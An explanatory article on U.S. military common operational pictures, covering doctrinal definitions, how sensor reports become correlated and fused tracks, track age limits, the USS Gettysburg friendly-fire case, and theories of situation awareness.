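# Common Operational Pictures and Commanders' Situational Awareness on the Modern Battlefield

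## What a common operational picture is in U.S. doctrine

A common operational picture (COP) is a shared display, usually a digital map, that shows military headquarters where forces are and what is happening. Symbols mark friendly, enemy and neutral forces, while lines and shaded areas mark boundaries, minefields, routes and anything else a headquarters needs to track. Several headquarters draw on the same stored information, so officers in different headquarters discussing an enemy column can be fairly sure they mean the same one. U.S. doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should operate, uses the term "common operational picture", but many people say "common operating picture" to mean the same thing, as does Air & Space Forces Magazine's *common operating picture* page.

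### From the paper map to the shared database

A commander is the officer who has authority over a force and is responsible for what it does. The staff help the commander by collecting reports, estimating what the enemy might do, working out plans and writing orders. Armies organize their commands in levels, called echelons. In the U.S. Army, a few battalions, each with several hundred soldiers, make up a brigade. A few brigades make up a division, which can have well over ten thousand soldiers, and two or more divisions make up a corps. The commander and staff at each echelon work from a command post, which may be a building, a cluster of tents or a few vehicles under camouflage nets. Command and control means the authority, people, processes and networks through which a commander directs forces.

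Commanders need a picture of the battlefield mainly because they cannot see all of it themselves. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, retells the battle of Austerlitz in 1805. From his command post, Napoleon could watch most of the force attacking his right flank, and signal-flag stations kept him in touch with the rest of the field. Later armies spread over far more ground than anyone could see from a hill, so their commanders came to depend on maps.

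For a long time, a common operational picture meant a paper map on a board. Staff officers covered it with clear sheets, called overlays, and drew unit positions on one, unit boundaries on another, and obstacles on a third. When a report of movement came in by radio or messenger, someone erased the symbol and redrew it in the new position. The Army still tells command posts to go back to maps and overlays when the network fails, though it warns that using them well takes training. It also regards gathering subordinates around one map as an application of the same idea of a common picture.

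When a COP is kept on paper, each command post has its own copy. Two neighboring brigades may each keep a good map and still disagree about who holds the village between them because only one heard the latest report. With a digital COP, command posts draw on the same information in a shared database.

### The Army's definition

Army Doctrine Publication 6-0 (ADP 6-0) defines the COP in one dense sentence in which most phrases add to the meaning.

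The definition of a common operational picture (COP) begins with "a display of relevant information". The Army would ideally have a single display, but it accepts several, along with graphics and written reports. It tells staffs to show only what bears on the commander's decisions. Staffs build the COP mainly from information they have already analyzed and evaluated. They draw on sources such as unit reports, the running estimates that staff sections keep on their own subjects (fuel or enemy strength, for example), and information that liaison officers bring back from other headquarters.

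The information lies "within a commander's area of interest", which is larger than the area the commander is responsible for. It includes neighboring areas and enemy territory from which something could affect the mission. For example, a brigade commander has no authority over a road twenty miles behind the enemy's front, but wants to know if there are tanks on it.

The rest of the definition calls for a display that suits the needs of whoever uses it and draws on "common data and information" that at least two commands share. "Common" therefore refers to the data, though headquarters' views of it may differ. Each echelon uses the shared information to make its own COP, showing what its commander needs to know.

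### The older wording

The official definition used to require much more. In December 2003 it was "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command", according to Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003), an article about the Defense Department's plans to move away from this idea. UDOP stands for user-defined operational picture. A department official told Nextgov that the goal was for everybody to understand what was happening rather than to have the same view, and that people should look at different things and then bring their views together. The department also had a "smart pull" policy, under which users fetch the information they need instead of waiting for somebody to send it.

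The old wording remained for years after this change in thinking. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (2012) still includes it in the glossary, marked as the approved definition for the whole Department of Defense. The body of the same instruction, however, defines a COP as a managed display that staffs can tailor, organize and arrange.

The Army seems to have changed its wording in steps. IT Law Wiki's *Common Operational Picture* entry includes a military definition that begins with "a single display", omitting "identical", and continues much like the 2019 text. By 2019 the Army had also removed "single" from the definition, keeping it only as an ideal in the next sentence.

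The old and new wordings also differ on what a COP is for. In the older one, the COP "facilitates collaborative planning and assists all echelons to achieve situational awareness". Situational awareness means perceiving what is present, grasping what it means and anticipating what comes next. The new Army definition states no purpose. This fits a rule in the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) that definitions should state what a thing is and leave out how or why people use it. The Army puts the purpose in a separate paragraph, where the aim is shared situational *understanding*. The change from awareness to understanding matters more than moving the purpose out of the definition, because in Army usage understanding has to come from a commander and is not contained in any display.

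The Army's 2019 wording appears to still be in force. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an Army War College article, bases its account of current doctrine on ADP 6-0. In *Episode 100* of an Army doctrine podcast, Thompson goes through the key manuals that the Army updated in 2025. The episode's listing includes the Army's basic manuals on operations but not ADP 6-0. Neither source is proof, and the listing may be incomplete.

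The joint definition, which applies across the services, is harder to confirm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page lists a December 2025 edition of the department's dictionary. Anyone could download the dictionary in 2021, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *DoD Terminology Program* page now directs readers to a site that requires a military access card for the full text, so readers without the card cannot compare its entry with the Army's. Sõnaveeb's *COP* entry, in a public database of military terms from Estonia, a NATO ally, gives both the tailored picture and the single identical display. The entry was last changed in July 2023, so both definitions were evidently still in circulation then. The exact wording matters less than it might seem, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe joint doctrine as official advice and put the commander's judgment above it in all situations.

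### Common data, different views

Tailoring the picture to each headquarters conflicts with keeping it common. If every headquarters looks at an identical display, a battalion commander has to search thousands of symbols for the few that are useful. But if each headquarters arranges its own display, two officers can discuss "the picture" by radio without realizing they are looking at different things.

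The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008) lets staffs tailor their displays to the mission. But they must register every position to the same mathematical model of the earth, the one that GPS uses, so that a given set of coordinates means the same spot everywhere. A site may use its own icons on its own screens, but it should use the standard military symbols when it sends anyone else a track, which is the stored record of one detected object, including its position, movement and identity. The Joint Chiefs also want those who receive filtered information to understand how the filtering affects it.

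Suppose a division attacks toward a river with its 1st Brigade in the north and its 2nd Brigade in the south. An enemy tank battalion waits in the woods opposite 2nd Brigade. The division staff displays each brigade as a single symbol, along with the bridges and the enemy tanks. The 1st Brigade staff displays its own companies and the minefields ahead of them, and hides nearly everything south of the boundary with 2nd Brigade. All three headquarters use the same database, which holds one track for the tank battalion.

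A drone crew sees the tanks leave the wood and drive north. Once the report is in the database, the symbol moves on the screens at division and at 2nd Brigade. Nothing changes on the screens at 1st Brigade, because its staff have filtered out the area the tanks are coming from. The brigade in most danger is therefore the last to notice, even though all three headquarters share the same data. 1st Brigade's area of interest, as the phrase is used in the definition, should have reached well past the brigade's own boundary.

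### Who maintains which picture

The Army uses "COP" for the picture at any echelon, down to a single command post. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the term more narrowly and have other names for the pictures at lower echelons. A combatant command is a standing headquarters that directs forces from all the services, often across a whole region, or theater. It can set up a joint task force for a particular operation, with components for air, land, maritime and special operations forces. The arrangement in the table comes from the Joint Chiefs' instructions of 2008 and 2012 and their *Operating Policy* (2024) for the computer system that carries the picture.

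| Picture | What it covers | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical picture | The battles and activities of one component of a joint task force | The component's commander |
| Common tactical picture | The whole area in which the joint task force operates | The task force commander, with a data network officer and cell |
| Theater COP | A combatant command's whole area of responsibility | The combatant commander, through a fusion center |
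| Global COP | Tracks from every combatant command | U.S. Strategic Command |
| Common intelligence picture | Adversary and neutral forces, from all intelligence sources | Intelligence staffs and agencies |

Information mostly flows upward through the first four. Under the 2012 instruction, the air component reports aircraft and space objects, the land component reports conventional ground forces, the special operations component reports its own ground troops, and the maritime component reports ships, submarines and naval aircraft. Each component sends its tactical picture to the task force, where the data network officer settles conflicts between reports and combines them into the common tactical picture. The task force commander shares this picture with the components and forwards it to the combatant command. In these terms, the COP on the wall of an Army brigade's command post would be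 a small part of the land component's tactical picture.

A theater COP differs from lower-level pictures in content as well as size. As the Joint Chiefs of Staff explained in 2008, a tactical display shows where things are now or were a moment ago. A theater COP combines selected parts of that display with slower information about logistics, weather, intelligence and the condition of units, so that its viewers can influence what happens next. Strictly, "top COP" means the server and workstation that host the theater commander's main copy, but officers also use the term for the picture itself.

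U.S. Strategic Command, best known for commanding nuclear forces, became the central manager of the global COP in January 2006, and the global COP went into operation that June. It combines the tracks from all the combatant commands and sends the result to them and to the services. The Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed the command in this role in 2024 and set standards for the sites that feed the picture. A critical site, such as a combatant command's headquarters, must be working 99.8 percent of the year, which leaves about seventeen and a half hours for unplanned outages. If tracks stop flowing from a task force's common tactical picture to the Top COP, that counts as an outage, and the site must report it within ten minutes of discovering it. The Joint Chiefs also publish desired limits on how old a track may be.

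The common intelligence picture covers everyone who is not on the friendly side, and it feeds the other pictures. In 2008 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed what intelligence adds to a COP: moving tracks of hostile and neutral forces, the enemy's order of battle (which units it has, how strong they are and where), and images. Intelligence organizations keep these up to date, and operations staffs use them. Defense intelligence agencies have tried repeatedly to build a common intelligence picture, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in March 2025.

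### From the picture to a decision

To prepare to use the display for decisions, a U.S. Army commander identifies, before the fighting starts, which decisions are likely to come up and which facts they will depend on. Each of these facts is a commander's critical information requirement. The requirements go into the plan or order so that everyone knows what to watch for. The Army advises commanders to keep the list short because a staff can remember and recognize only so many. Commanders add and delete items as the operation goes on.

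The intelligence officer manages priority intelligence requirements, which concern the enemy or the surroundings. The operations officer manages friendly force information requirements, which concern the commander's own troops, support or time. In the river attack, the division commander might ask to be told if the enemy tanks leave the wood, and in which direction, to decide where to send the division's attack helicopters. The commander might also ask whether 2nd Brigade has enough fuel to reach the river. Because the commander has asked about the tanks, the staff know to report at once when the tank symbol starts to move, even if many other symbols are moving too.

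Commanders cannot anticipate everything they will need to know, so the Army has a further category, exceptional information, for events that would have been on the list if anyone had foreseen them. Subordinates have to recognize these events themselves, and the Army prefers that they report an event when in doubt. It also warns commanders against requesting too much information. Units that spend time answering requests have less time for the operation, and tired staffs may miss the important requests. The Army sees the search for perfect situational understanding as one cause of excessive requests.

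Situational understanding is the Army's term for what commanders reach "by applying judgment to the COP". For example, a division's COP might show an enemy tank battalion moving north, but the symbol would look the same whether the battalion was about to attack 1st Brigade, pulling back toward a road, or acting as bait. The commander has to weigh the track against the terrain, the enemy's habits and what the brigade commanders said that morning. The Army also acknowledges that delay, enemy deception and error can make part of the picture false. Two competent commanders could look at the same COP and reach different conclusions, so the Army wants commanders to share an understanding as well as data. Commanders who share that understanding can foresee how their decisions will affect the rest of the force.

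The last step is mission command, the Army's approach of stating an intent and leaving subordinates free to decide how to achieve it. The idea goes back to Prussian reformers, who concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. For some years the Army also used "mission command" in place of "command and control", which confused people. The 2019 manual separates the two terms again, and *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) presents it as a response to the lessons of that period.

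Under mission command, subordinates use the COP together with the commander's intent. Suppose the division commander intends to hold a bridge over the river by dusk. The commander of 2nd Brigade sees on the COP that the tanks opposite have gone, knows the intent, and pushes for the bridge without waiting for an order. The commander of 1st Brigade, who has been warned about the tanks, prepares to stop them. The shared intent directs both actions toward the same result. With the COP alone, 2nd Brigade might just as reasonably have chased the tanks.

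The Army illustrates the common operational picture with an example from the Gulf War that involved no screen. On January 17, 1991, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, commander of VII Corps, was visiting one of his divisions in Saudi Arabia when a radio report told him that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border. Within seconds, his aviation brigade commander, who had overheard the report, said on the same radio net that he had already alerted two battalions of attack helicopters. The commander of the nearest cavalry regiment called to say that he had ordered a unit forward to find the enemy. Both commanders had the information because they were listening to a shared channel, and neither waited for Franks before acting. The Army credits training, teamwork and trust for their confidence in doing so.

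A detailed COP can also tempt a general who can see every company to start giving companies orders. The Army holds that lower commanders usually understand their own situations best, so those above them should set few limits and leave room for initiative. It also expects commanders to assume that the enemy or the conditions will interrupt their communications, and to write intents and orders that subordinates can still follow without them. If the network drops while 2nd Brigade is on its way to the bridge, its staff will have to use a paper map, but its commander will still know what the division wants done by dusk.

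## How reports become symbols on the map

In the river attack, the tank symbol moved as soon as the drone crew's report was in the database. Before that, someone had to send the report, and software had to match it to a known object and combine it with what the database already held. Each step takes time and can leave a wrong symbol on the map. Suppose an enemy reconnaissance drone now crosses the river toward 1st Brigade, flying at 50 meters per second, or about 110 miles per hour.

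### Detection and the first report

An air-defense radar sends out radio pulses and receives echoes from the drone. Each echo gives the drone's distance and direction at a single moment. After several echoes, the radar's computer can estimate the drone's speed and heading, and it opens a track. No radar measures position exactly, so a good track includes an estimate of its error. The track does not yet include who owns the drone.

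Other sensors provide different information about the drone. A receiver that picks up its radio signals may give its direction but not its distance, while a soldier with binoculars might recognize the model but misjudge its position by half a mile. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking*, a manufacturer's handbook, lists radar, sonar, electronic warfare and visual observation among the sources that feed military data links, along with reports that units send about themselves. In the Battle of Britain, operators had to pass radar tracks by voice, which was slow and difficult.

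Soldiers still fall back on voice when there is no data link. Army Study Guide's *Trackpoint Report*, an unofficial copy of an Army format, lists what they read out: the date and time, the reporting unit, whether the object is friendly, unknown or hostile, its grid position, its track number and its heading. They use the same form to open, update or drop a track. A digital message about the drone contains much the same information, but a computer fills it in.

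### The routes into the database

The radar's report is only one input to the COP. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2008 instruction lists five ways information arrives: automatic detection by sensors, automatic reports from units of their own positions, transfers from other databases, intelligence broadcasts, and reports typed in by hand.

Friendly forces are the easiest to place. A tracking device in a vehicle works out its position from GPS signals and sends it, usually by satellite, with a code that identifies the vehicle. The military calls this blue force tracking, after the color of friendly symbols. A vehicle with no device, or with one that has failed, sends nothing, so a patch of map that looks empty may still contain friendly troops.

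The radar's track of the enemy drone would probably travel over Link 16, an encrypted radio network that connects aircraft, ships and ground stations. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), which uses an older American name for Link 16, explains how participants share the network. Their radios divide time into 12-second frames, and each frame into 1,536 slots of just under eight milliseconds. Planners give each participant certain slots to transmit in, and it listens during the others. Some transmissions contain the participant's own position and identity, so Link 16 also tracks friendly forces.

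Link 16 does not depend on a control station, whereas the older Link 11 went down if the control station running its network stopped working. One participant must set the time when a Link 16 network starts, but the network can then run for hours without that participant. The radios hop among 51 frequencies about 77,000 times a second, which makes them harder to jam. They generally need a clear line of sight, however, so a hill between the radar and 1st Brigade's command post could block the track unless an aircraft or another station relays it.

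Intelligence broadcasts carry tracks from national, theater and tactical collection, including objects that no radar in the division can see. Some of this information reaches the COP within moments. The rest goes first to an intelligence center, where analysts add context and match it with other reports. The Joint Chiefs of Staff regard the processed version as highly valuable but warn track managers to watch its age, because a moving object such as a drone will have changed position during the analysis.

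The Joint Chiefs like typed reports least because they take time and labor. Commanders can limit them to the most important items to avoid overwhelming the staff, but any force without an automatic connection still needs them. If a patrol without a data terminal reports the drone by radio, someone at a command post has to type in its position, and one wrong digit in a grid coordinate can misplace the drone on the map by miles.

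At the joint level, all these routes lead to the Global Command and Control System-Joint (GCCS-J), a network of servers at many headquarters that together maintain a database of tracks and units. Information enters at correlation sites, such as a task force headquarters or a major intelligence center, which forward their pictures to the theater's fusion center. In 2024 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called GCCS-J the Defense Department's system of record for joint command and control. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which develops it, has been adding web access and machine learning, according to AFCEA's *DISA’s Modernized C2 Systems Enter Web-Based Era*.

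The servers exchange the results of matching and fusion as well as raw reports. If one site correctly recognizes that two tracks are the same drone, the other sites benefit, but a mistaken merge can spread the same way. The 2008 instruction therefore warns staffs to know every connection between servers so that they don't change the picture by accident. It also limits each combatant command to sharing information that originates in its own area, because a track that arrived through two commands could appear twice.

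GCCS-J can also delay a track without losing it. The 2024 policy counts an increase in latency, the time between an event and its appearance on the display, as an outage if it makes the global COP less timely. Critical sites must average at least 1,000 hours between outages, which allows up to eight or nine a year on average. Other systems can display GCCS-J data, but those who build the connection must explain how promptly and how often their system will process it. Without that information, an officer comparing two screens could mistake a difference in delay for a difference on the battlefield.

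### Matching a report to a track

A few seconds after the first radar opens its track, a second radar reports something close by. It may have seen the same drone, or there may be two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use "correlation" for matching a report to an existing track. A standard test in tracking software compares the distance between the two with the distance that measurement error could explain:

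d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is the position in the new report, written as two numbers, such as meters east and meters north of a reference point.
- ẑ, pronounced "z-hat", is where the software expects the tracked object to be at the time of the new report, based on its last position, speed and heading.
- z − ẑ is the gap between the reported and expected positions.
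- S is the covariance matrix of that gap, a two-by-two table of how large the errors in each direction are likely to be and how far they go together. If the errors in the track and the report are independent, S is the sum of their two error matrices.
- S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. Multiplying by it has the effect of dividing the gap by the expected error.
- ᵀ means transpose, which turns the column of two numbers into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number.
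- d² is that number, the squared gap measured in units of expected error. Its square root, d, is known as the Mahalanobis distance.

A small d² means that error alone could easily explain the gap. The software sets a cutoff, c, and rejects a match if d² exceeds it. If the report does come from the tracked drone and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the chance that d² exceeds c is e^(−c/2), where e is about 2.718. Setting c to 5.99 makes that chance 5 percent, so the software keeps 95 percent of the correct matches.

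Suppose that the track and the report each have a standard error of 200 meters east-west and 200 meters north-south, and that they lie 300 meters apart. The errors are the same in both directions and independent, so the matrix calculation reduces to simple division:

d² = 300² / (200² + 200²) = 90,000 / 80,000 ≈ 1.1

This is far below 5.99, so the software accepts the report as a possible match for the track. It would accept any report within about 690 meters of the expected position. Accepting one at 300 meters is reasonable because, with errors this large, more than half of the reports on a single drone would land at least that far away.

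But there may be two drones. If they fly 300 meters apart and the errors are as above, a report on one will pass the test against the other's track about 86 percent of the time. A report on the correct drone passes 95 percent of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes them, and the map can show one symbol where there should be two. With better sensors, whose errors were 20 meters instead of 200, d² for the same gap would rise to about 112, and the software would keep their tracks separate.

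Software can also compare altitude, speed, radio emissions and identification codes. These easily distinguish a drone from a helicopter passing below it, but they are less useful for two drones of the same model flying together. If several reports arrive at once, the software can look for the set of matches between reports and tracks that fits best overall. Even then, it may swap the track numbers of two drones whose paths cross, leaving each symbol in the right place but with the other drone's history.

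The software can also make the opposite mistake and show one drone as two. Suppose the drone is flying east when the radar last detects it, then immediately turns north. Thirty seconds later, the software predicts a position 1,500 meters to the east, but a new report places the drone 1,500 meters to the north. With the same 200-meter errors, d² is about 56, so the software rejects the match and opens a second track. For a while the map shows two drones, although there is no drone at the eastbound symbol.

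Engineers can reduce this problem by making S larger to allow for turns, but a larger S also makes the software more likely to accept a report on another nearby drone. No cutoff avoids both mistakes when the sensors are poor and the aircraft are close together.

Misaligned sensors also cause duplicates. A radar whose north alignment is off by one degree will misplace a drone 50 kilometers away by about 870 meters, which is enough to push d² past the cutoff even if every other measurement is perfect. The track and the report would each look sound alone, and only comparing the radars would reveal the fault.

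### Combining the reports

Once the software has matched the second radar's report to the track, it can combine the two through data fusion, which merges reports from several sources into one estimate of what is there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish fusion from correlation because fusion comes after the match and refines the track. Fusion can add facts that the radar could not have supplied, such as the drone's model or the unit that operates it.

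For position, the simplest method is a weighted average. If the two estimates along one axis are x₁ and x₂, with standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

When two independent measurements of one drone's position are combined, the more precise one gets more weight. A report with a 50-meter error gets sixteen times the weight of one with a 200-meter error. If both errors are 200 meters, the combined estimate lies halfway between the two positions, and its standard error falls to about 141 meters.

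The same arithmetic makes a mistaken merge look convincing. If the reports came from two drones 300 meters apart, the combined symbol sits halfway between the reported positions, where there may be no drone. Yet an officer who checks the track will find two sources and a smaller stated error, which are normally reasons to trust it.

Fusion can also count one observation twice. The first radar's sighting might reach the database once over Link 16 and again through an intelligence broadcast. If the software treats the two messages as independent, it will lower its error estimate from 200 meters to 141 even though nobody made a second measurement. To prevent this, the record needs to show which sensor made the original observation as well as who forwarded it.

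### Identifying the object

The track now has a position and a speed, but the staff still need to know whose aircraft it is. Joint displays can label a track as friendly, assumed friendly, neutral, suspect, hostile, unknown, or pending, which means nobody has evaluated it yet. The label determines the symbol. In the standard set, friendly symbols are blue and hostile ones are red, with different shapes so that people can tell them apart without color.

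Operators can choose a label by comparing the track with the day's planned flights or with the positions that friendly aircraft send over Link 16. They can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder returns a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since the transponder or the radio may have failed.

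A wrong label on a track can contribute to friendly fire. In the early hours of December 22, 2024, local time, the U.S. Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea. The first missile hit its target after the two crew members had begun to eject, and the second passed within a plane length or two of the other jet. The Navy's investigation, described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the cruiser's tracks for both jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The cruiser's crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

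The two usual safeguards, Link 16 and IFF, had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 had regular outages, including one of about three hours that ended a little over two hours before the shooting, and the IFF equipment had repeatedly failed. Investigators partly blamed a false belief that both were working. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the watch team did not clearly understand which identification functions they could rely on. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage shortly before the shooting while a helicopter landed.

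The strike group had information that could have corrected the mistake. At about the time of the first launch, its lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others had identified an incoming anti-ship missile, and someone called over the radio to stop shooting. The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Air Force Times notes that the Navy removed many of the investigation's conclusions from the public version. Even so, because the missiles found the aircraft, the known facts point to a failure in the labels and in how people handled them.

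### The people who manage tracks

Software handles most matches, but people set the rules and settle the difficult cases. Track managers work at the fusion center, the task force and its component headquarters. They look for duplicate symbols for the same object, single symbols that combine two objects, and conflicts over names or identities. In the example, the air component's track manager, whose responsibility extends up to 100,000 feet under the 2008 instruction, would normally handle the drone.

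The joint interface control officer is in charge of the data links, which are the main source for the common tactical picture. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on the role, *Joint Data Network Operations* (2014), allows only one such officer in a joint task force and usually places the post in the air operations center or the task force headquarters. The manual puts the total requirement at 164 officers with this training across the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and their components.

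A joint track data coordinator works for the interface control officer and monitors the quality of all tracks on the links. When two units disagree about the drone, the coordinator tells them about the conflict and helps resolve it. The cause might be an operator's mistake or a difference in how two systems handle the same standard message. To prevent duplicates, reporting rules and matching software determine which of the units that can see the drone should report it to everyone else.

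Under the 2008 instruction, only the authority that reports a track may merge or delete it, although the theater track manager and certain designated sites can step in when they have enough information to show that the track is wrong. This stops a distant headquarters from removing a real drone from the map because it looks like a duplicate, but a brigade officer who sees a mistake may have to call someone else to correct it. A sample order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2012) requires every site with an active server to watch a shared chat channel around the clock, partly to coordinate the picture and sort out faults.

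Some objects are missing from the map because nobody detected them, and others because reporting rules or system settings exclude them. The land component normally reports conventional units down to at least two echelons below its own, so smaller units may not appear unless someone needs the detail. Special operations troops appear only where secrecy allows. Filters can also keep a track from reaching a site. A track manager looking for a missing drone has to check these rules and filters as well as the radar.

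### When a track is too old

The drone flies behind a ridge and both radars lose it. Its last track is still in the database, and the software can keep the symbol where it was or move it forward at the last known speed. Either way, the position becomes less reliable every second. The Joint Chiefs of Staff published these guidelines in 2008 for how old a track may become:

| Type of track | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile | Unknown |
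|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Ships | 15 minutes | 6 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Submarines | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Conventional ground forces | 4 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours | 2 hours |

The table shows when a track is too old, not how often it normally updates. A Link 16 participant with a suitable slot in every frame could send its position fifteen times in three minutes. If an aircraft's track is three minutes old, several expected updates have probably not arrived.

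A commander may allow older tracks in special situations. The Joint Chiefs took the figures from a report on a 2002 exercise, before small drones were common on the battlefield. They have since revised the reporting rules, so the current limits may differ. The latest revision shown in their 2024 policy is from August 2020.

The distance a drone may have moved since its last report is its speed multiplied by the report's age. At 50 meters per second, the drone covers 600 meters in the 12 seconds of one Link 16 frame and 9 kilometers in three minutes. If it could have turned in any direction as soon as the radars lost it, after three minutes it may be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 9 kilometers and an area of about 254 square kilometers. The 200-meter error in the radar's measurement is small by comparison.

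Doubling the age doubles the radius and makes the area four times as large. A known heading can narrow the search, since few aircraft turn around at random, but an enemy who knows the radars have lost the drone has a good reason to turn it. A larger area of possible positions also means a larger S, so when a drone comes out from behind the ridge, the software may accept it as the old one even if it is a different drone.

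Ground tracks move more slowly but can stay on the map much longer. A column averaging 15 kilometers per hour could be 60 kilometers away after four hours. The 24-hour limit for hostile ground forces is reasonable for a unit that has dug in, and it allows for the enemy not reporting its own position. It works much less well for the tank battalion in the wood once the tanks start moving.

Someone eventually has to decide whether to delete the drone's symbol from the map. The 2012 sample order sets an update limit of three minutes and a deletion limit of one hour for aircraft, compared with 15 minutes and 24 hours for ships. The drone's symbol could therefore remain on the map for 57 minutes after it became too old, by which time the drone could have flown 180 kilometers if its fuel lasted. Deleting the symbol earlier would remove a misleading position, but also the only sign on the map that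 an enemy drone was in the area. The Joint Chiefs call for extreme caution in deleting any track, to avoid losing relevant information.

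## From picture to awareness

A track can be accurate, recent and correctly labeled and still be useless to a commander who overlooks or misinterprets it. The value of a common operational picture (COP) therefore depends partly on what the people looking at it come to know. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this knowledge situational awareness or situation awareness. Their interest in it grew mainly out of aviation accidents, according to IEEE's *Situational Awareness*. *State-of-Science*, a review of the field, charts the phrase's use over time and shows that it hardly appeared in print before the late 1980s, when Mica Endsley and a few other researchers began to write about it.

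### The three levels

Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) contains the best-known model, which divides awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose that in the river attack, 1st Brigade's intelligence officer has the enemy tank battalion on the screen. The officer perceives that its symbol is moving north at 15 kilometers per hour. Knowing where the brigade's companies are, the officer comprehends that the tanks are heading for its open flank. The tanks are 10 kilometers away, so the officer projects that they will arrive in about 40 minutes, before the brigade can move its anti-tank weapons.

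A digital map can supply most of the information needed for perception: where an object is, how fast it is moving and whose it is. Someone still has to look at the right part of the screen. The map helps less with comprehension. It can show the boundary, the minefields and the roads, but an officer has to know the plan and the enemy to understand what a movement means. The Army's term "situational understanding" overlaps with much of what comprehension covers.

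Software can help with projection by extending a track at its last known speed and heading. This works for a ship in open water but less well for a tank battalion, whose commander may stop, turn or split the force after seeing that a bridge is down. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, endorses Endsley's concept and singles out projection as important and difficult.

In Endsley's account, attention and working memory limit awareness. A person can watch only so much at once and can hold only a few items in memory for a short time. Endsley suggests that people get around these limits partly through mental models, the expectations they have built up from training and experience. An officer who has seen many river crossings can recognize a flank attack from two or three symbols, while a beginner would have to study the whole map.

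A COP reduces the load on working memory because nobody has to remember where every unit is. However, it can increase the demand on attention because each added symbol competes with the others. This is a practical reason for the Army's advice to show only what is relevant to the commander's decisions.

Endsley also separates awareness from situation assessment, the work of acquiring it. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* quotes her description of awareness as "a state of knowledge". Two officers might assess a situation differently, one by studying the map and the other by listening to the radio, and end up knowing the same things.

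### Measuring awareness by stopping the action

If awareness is a state of knowledge, researchers can test it with questions. Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Participants, such as pilots or a brigade staff, work through a simulated battle while a computer records where everything actually is. The researchers freeze the simulation and blank the screens at unpredictable moments. Each time, the participants answer questions from memory before the simulation resumes. The researchers then compare the answers with the computer's record.

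The questions can cover all three levels. In the river attack they might look like this:

| Level | What a digital map can supply | A possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reported position, speed, heading and identity | Where is the enemy tank battalion? |
| Comprehension | Boundaries, obstacles and routes that help explain a movement | Which brigade does it threaten most? |
| Projection | The track extended at its last speed and heading | Where will it be in 30 minutes? |

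Researchers can also compare each answer with what was on the screen. If an officer marks the tanks exactly where the map had them, but the map was half an hour out of date, the officer read it correctly and the fault is in how the tanks' movement was reported or processed. If the map was right and the officer was wrong, the problem is in how the map presented the information or how the officer took it in. Better sensors would help with the first kind of error but do little about the second.

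Other ways of measuring awareness are easier but weaker. Participants can rate their own awareness after an exercise, but officers who failed to notice some tanks won't know to rate themselves lower. Judging awareness by who won the simulated battle is no better, because the result can also depend on luck and the quality of the commander's plan.

SAGAT has its own drawbacks. Stopping a battle interrupts the thinking that the researchers want to study, and nobody can do it in real combat. The questions also reflect what the researchers consider important. More seriously, particularly for a COP, blanking the screen turns the exercise into a memory test. An officer who could find 2nd Brigade's fuel level in two seconds but cannot recall it gets no credit, even though one purpose of the display is to spare people from memorizing such things.

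### Awareness in a team

The people in a headquarters do not all need to know the same things. In Endsley's approach, a team has good awareness when each member knows what his or her own job requires. Shared awareness concerns only the information that members' jobs have in common. The commander of 1st Brigade has little use for 2nd Brigade's fuel figures, but both commanders need to know where the enemy tanks are.

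Freezing an exercise and asking both commanders at once where the tanks are would show whether they share that knowledge. Both may place the tanks correctly. If their answers differ, talking to each other may expose the mistake. The most dangerous result is that both give the same wrong answer, because their agreement then looks like confirmation. A COP makes disagreements less likely, but it can make shared errors more likely, since both commanders may be reading the same misplaced symbol.

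Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues argue instead that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, with each part holding a piece of it. In the river attack, the drone crew have seen the tanks leave the wood, the database stores the tanks' new position, and the division's intelligence officer knows what an attack on the flank would mean. Nobody has all of this information, and the theory of distributed situation awareness holds that nobody needs all of it, as long as the right piece reaches the right person in time.

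The two views lead to different remedies. When 1st Brigade's staff filter the tanks off their screens, a researcher following Endsley would say the staff lack awareness of the tanks and would examine their display, training and workload. A researcher following Stanton and Salmon would say the system had the information but lost the connection between the database and the brigade. The distributed view fits the USS Gettysburg case well, because the strike group's lawyer read the tracks correctly but the officer in charge did not order a cease-fire in time.

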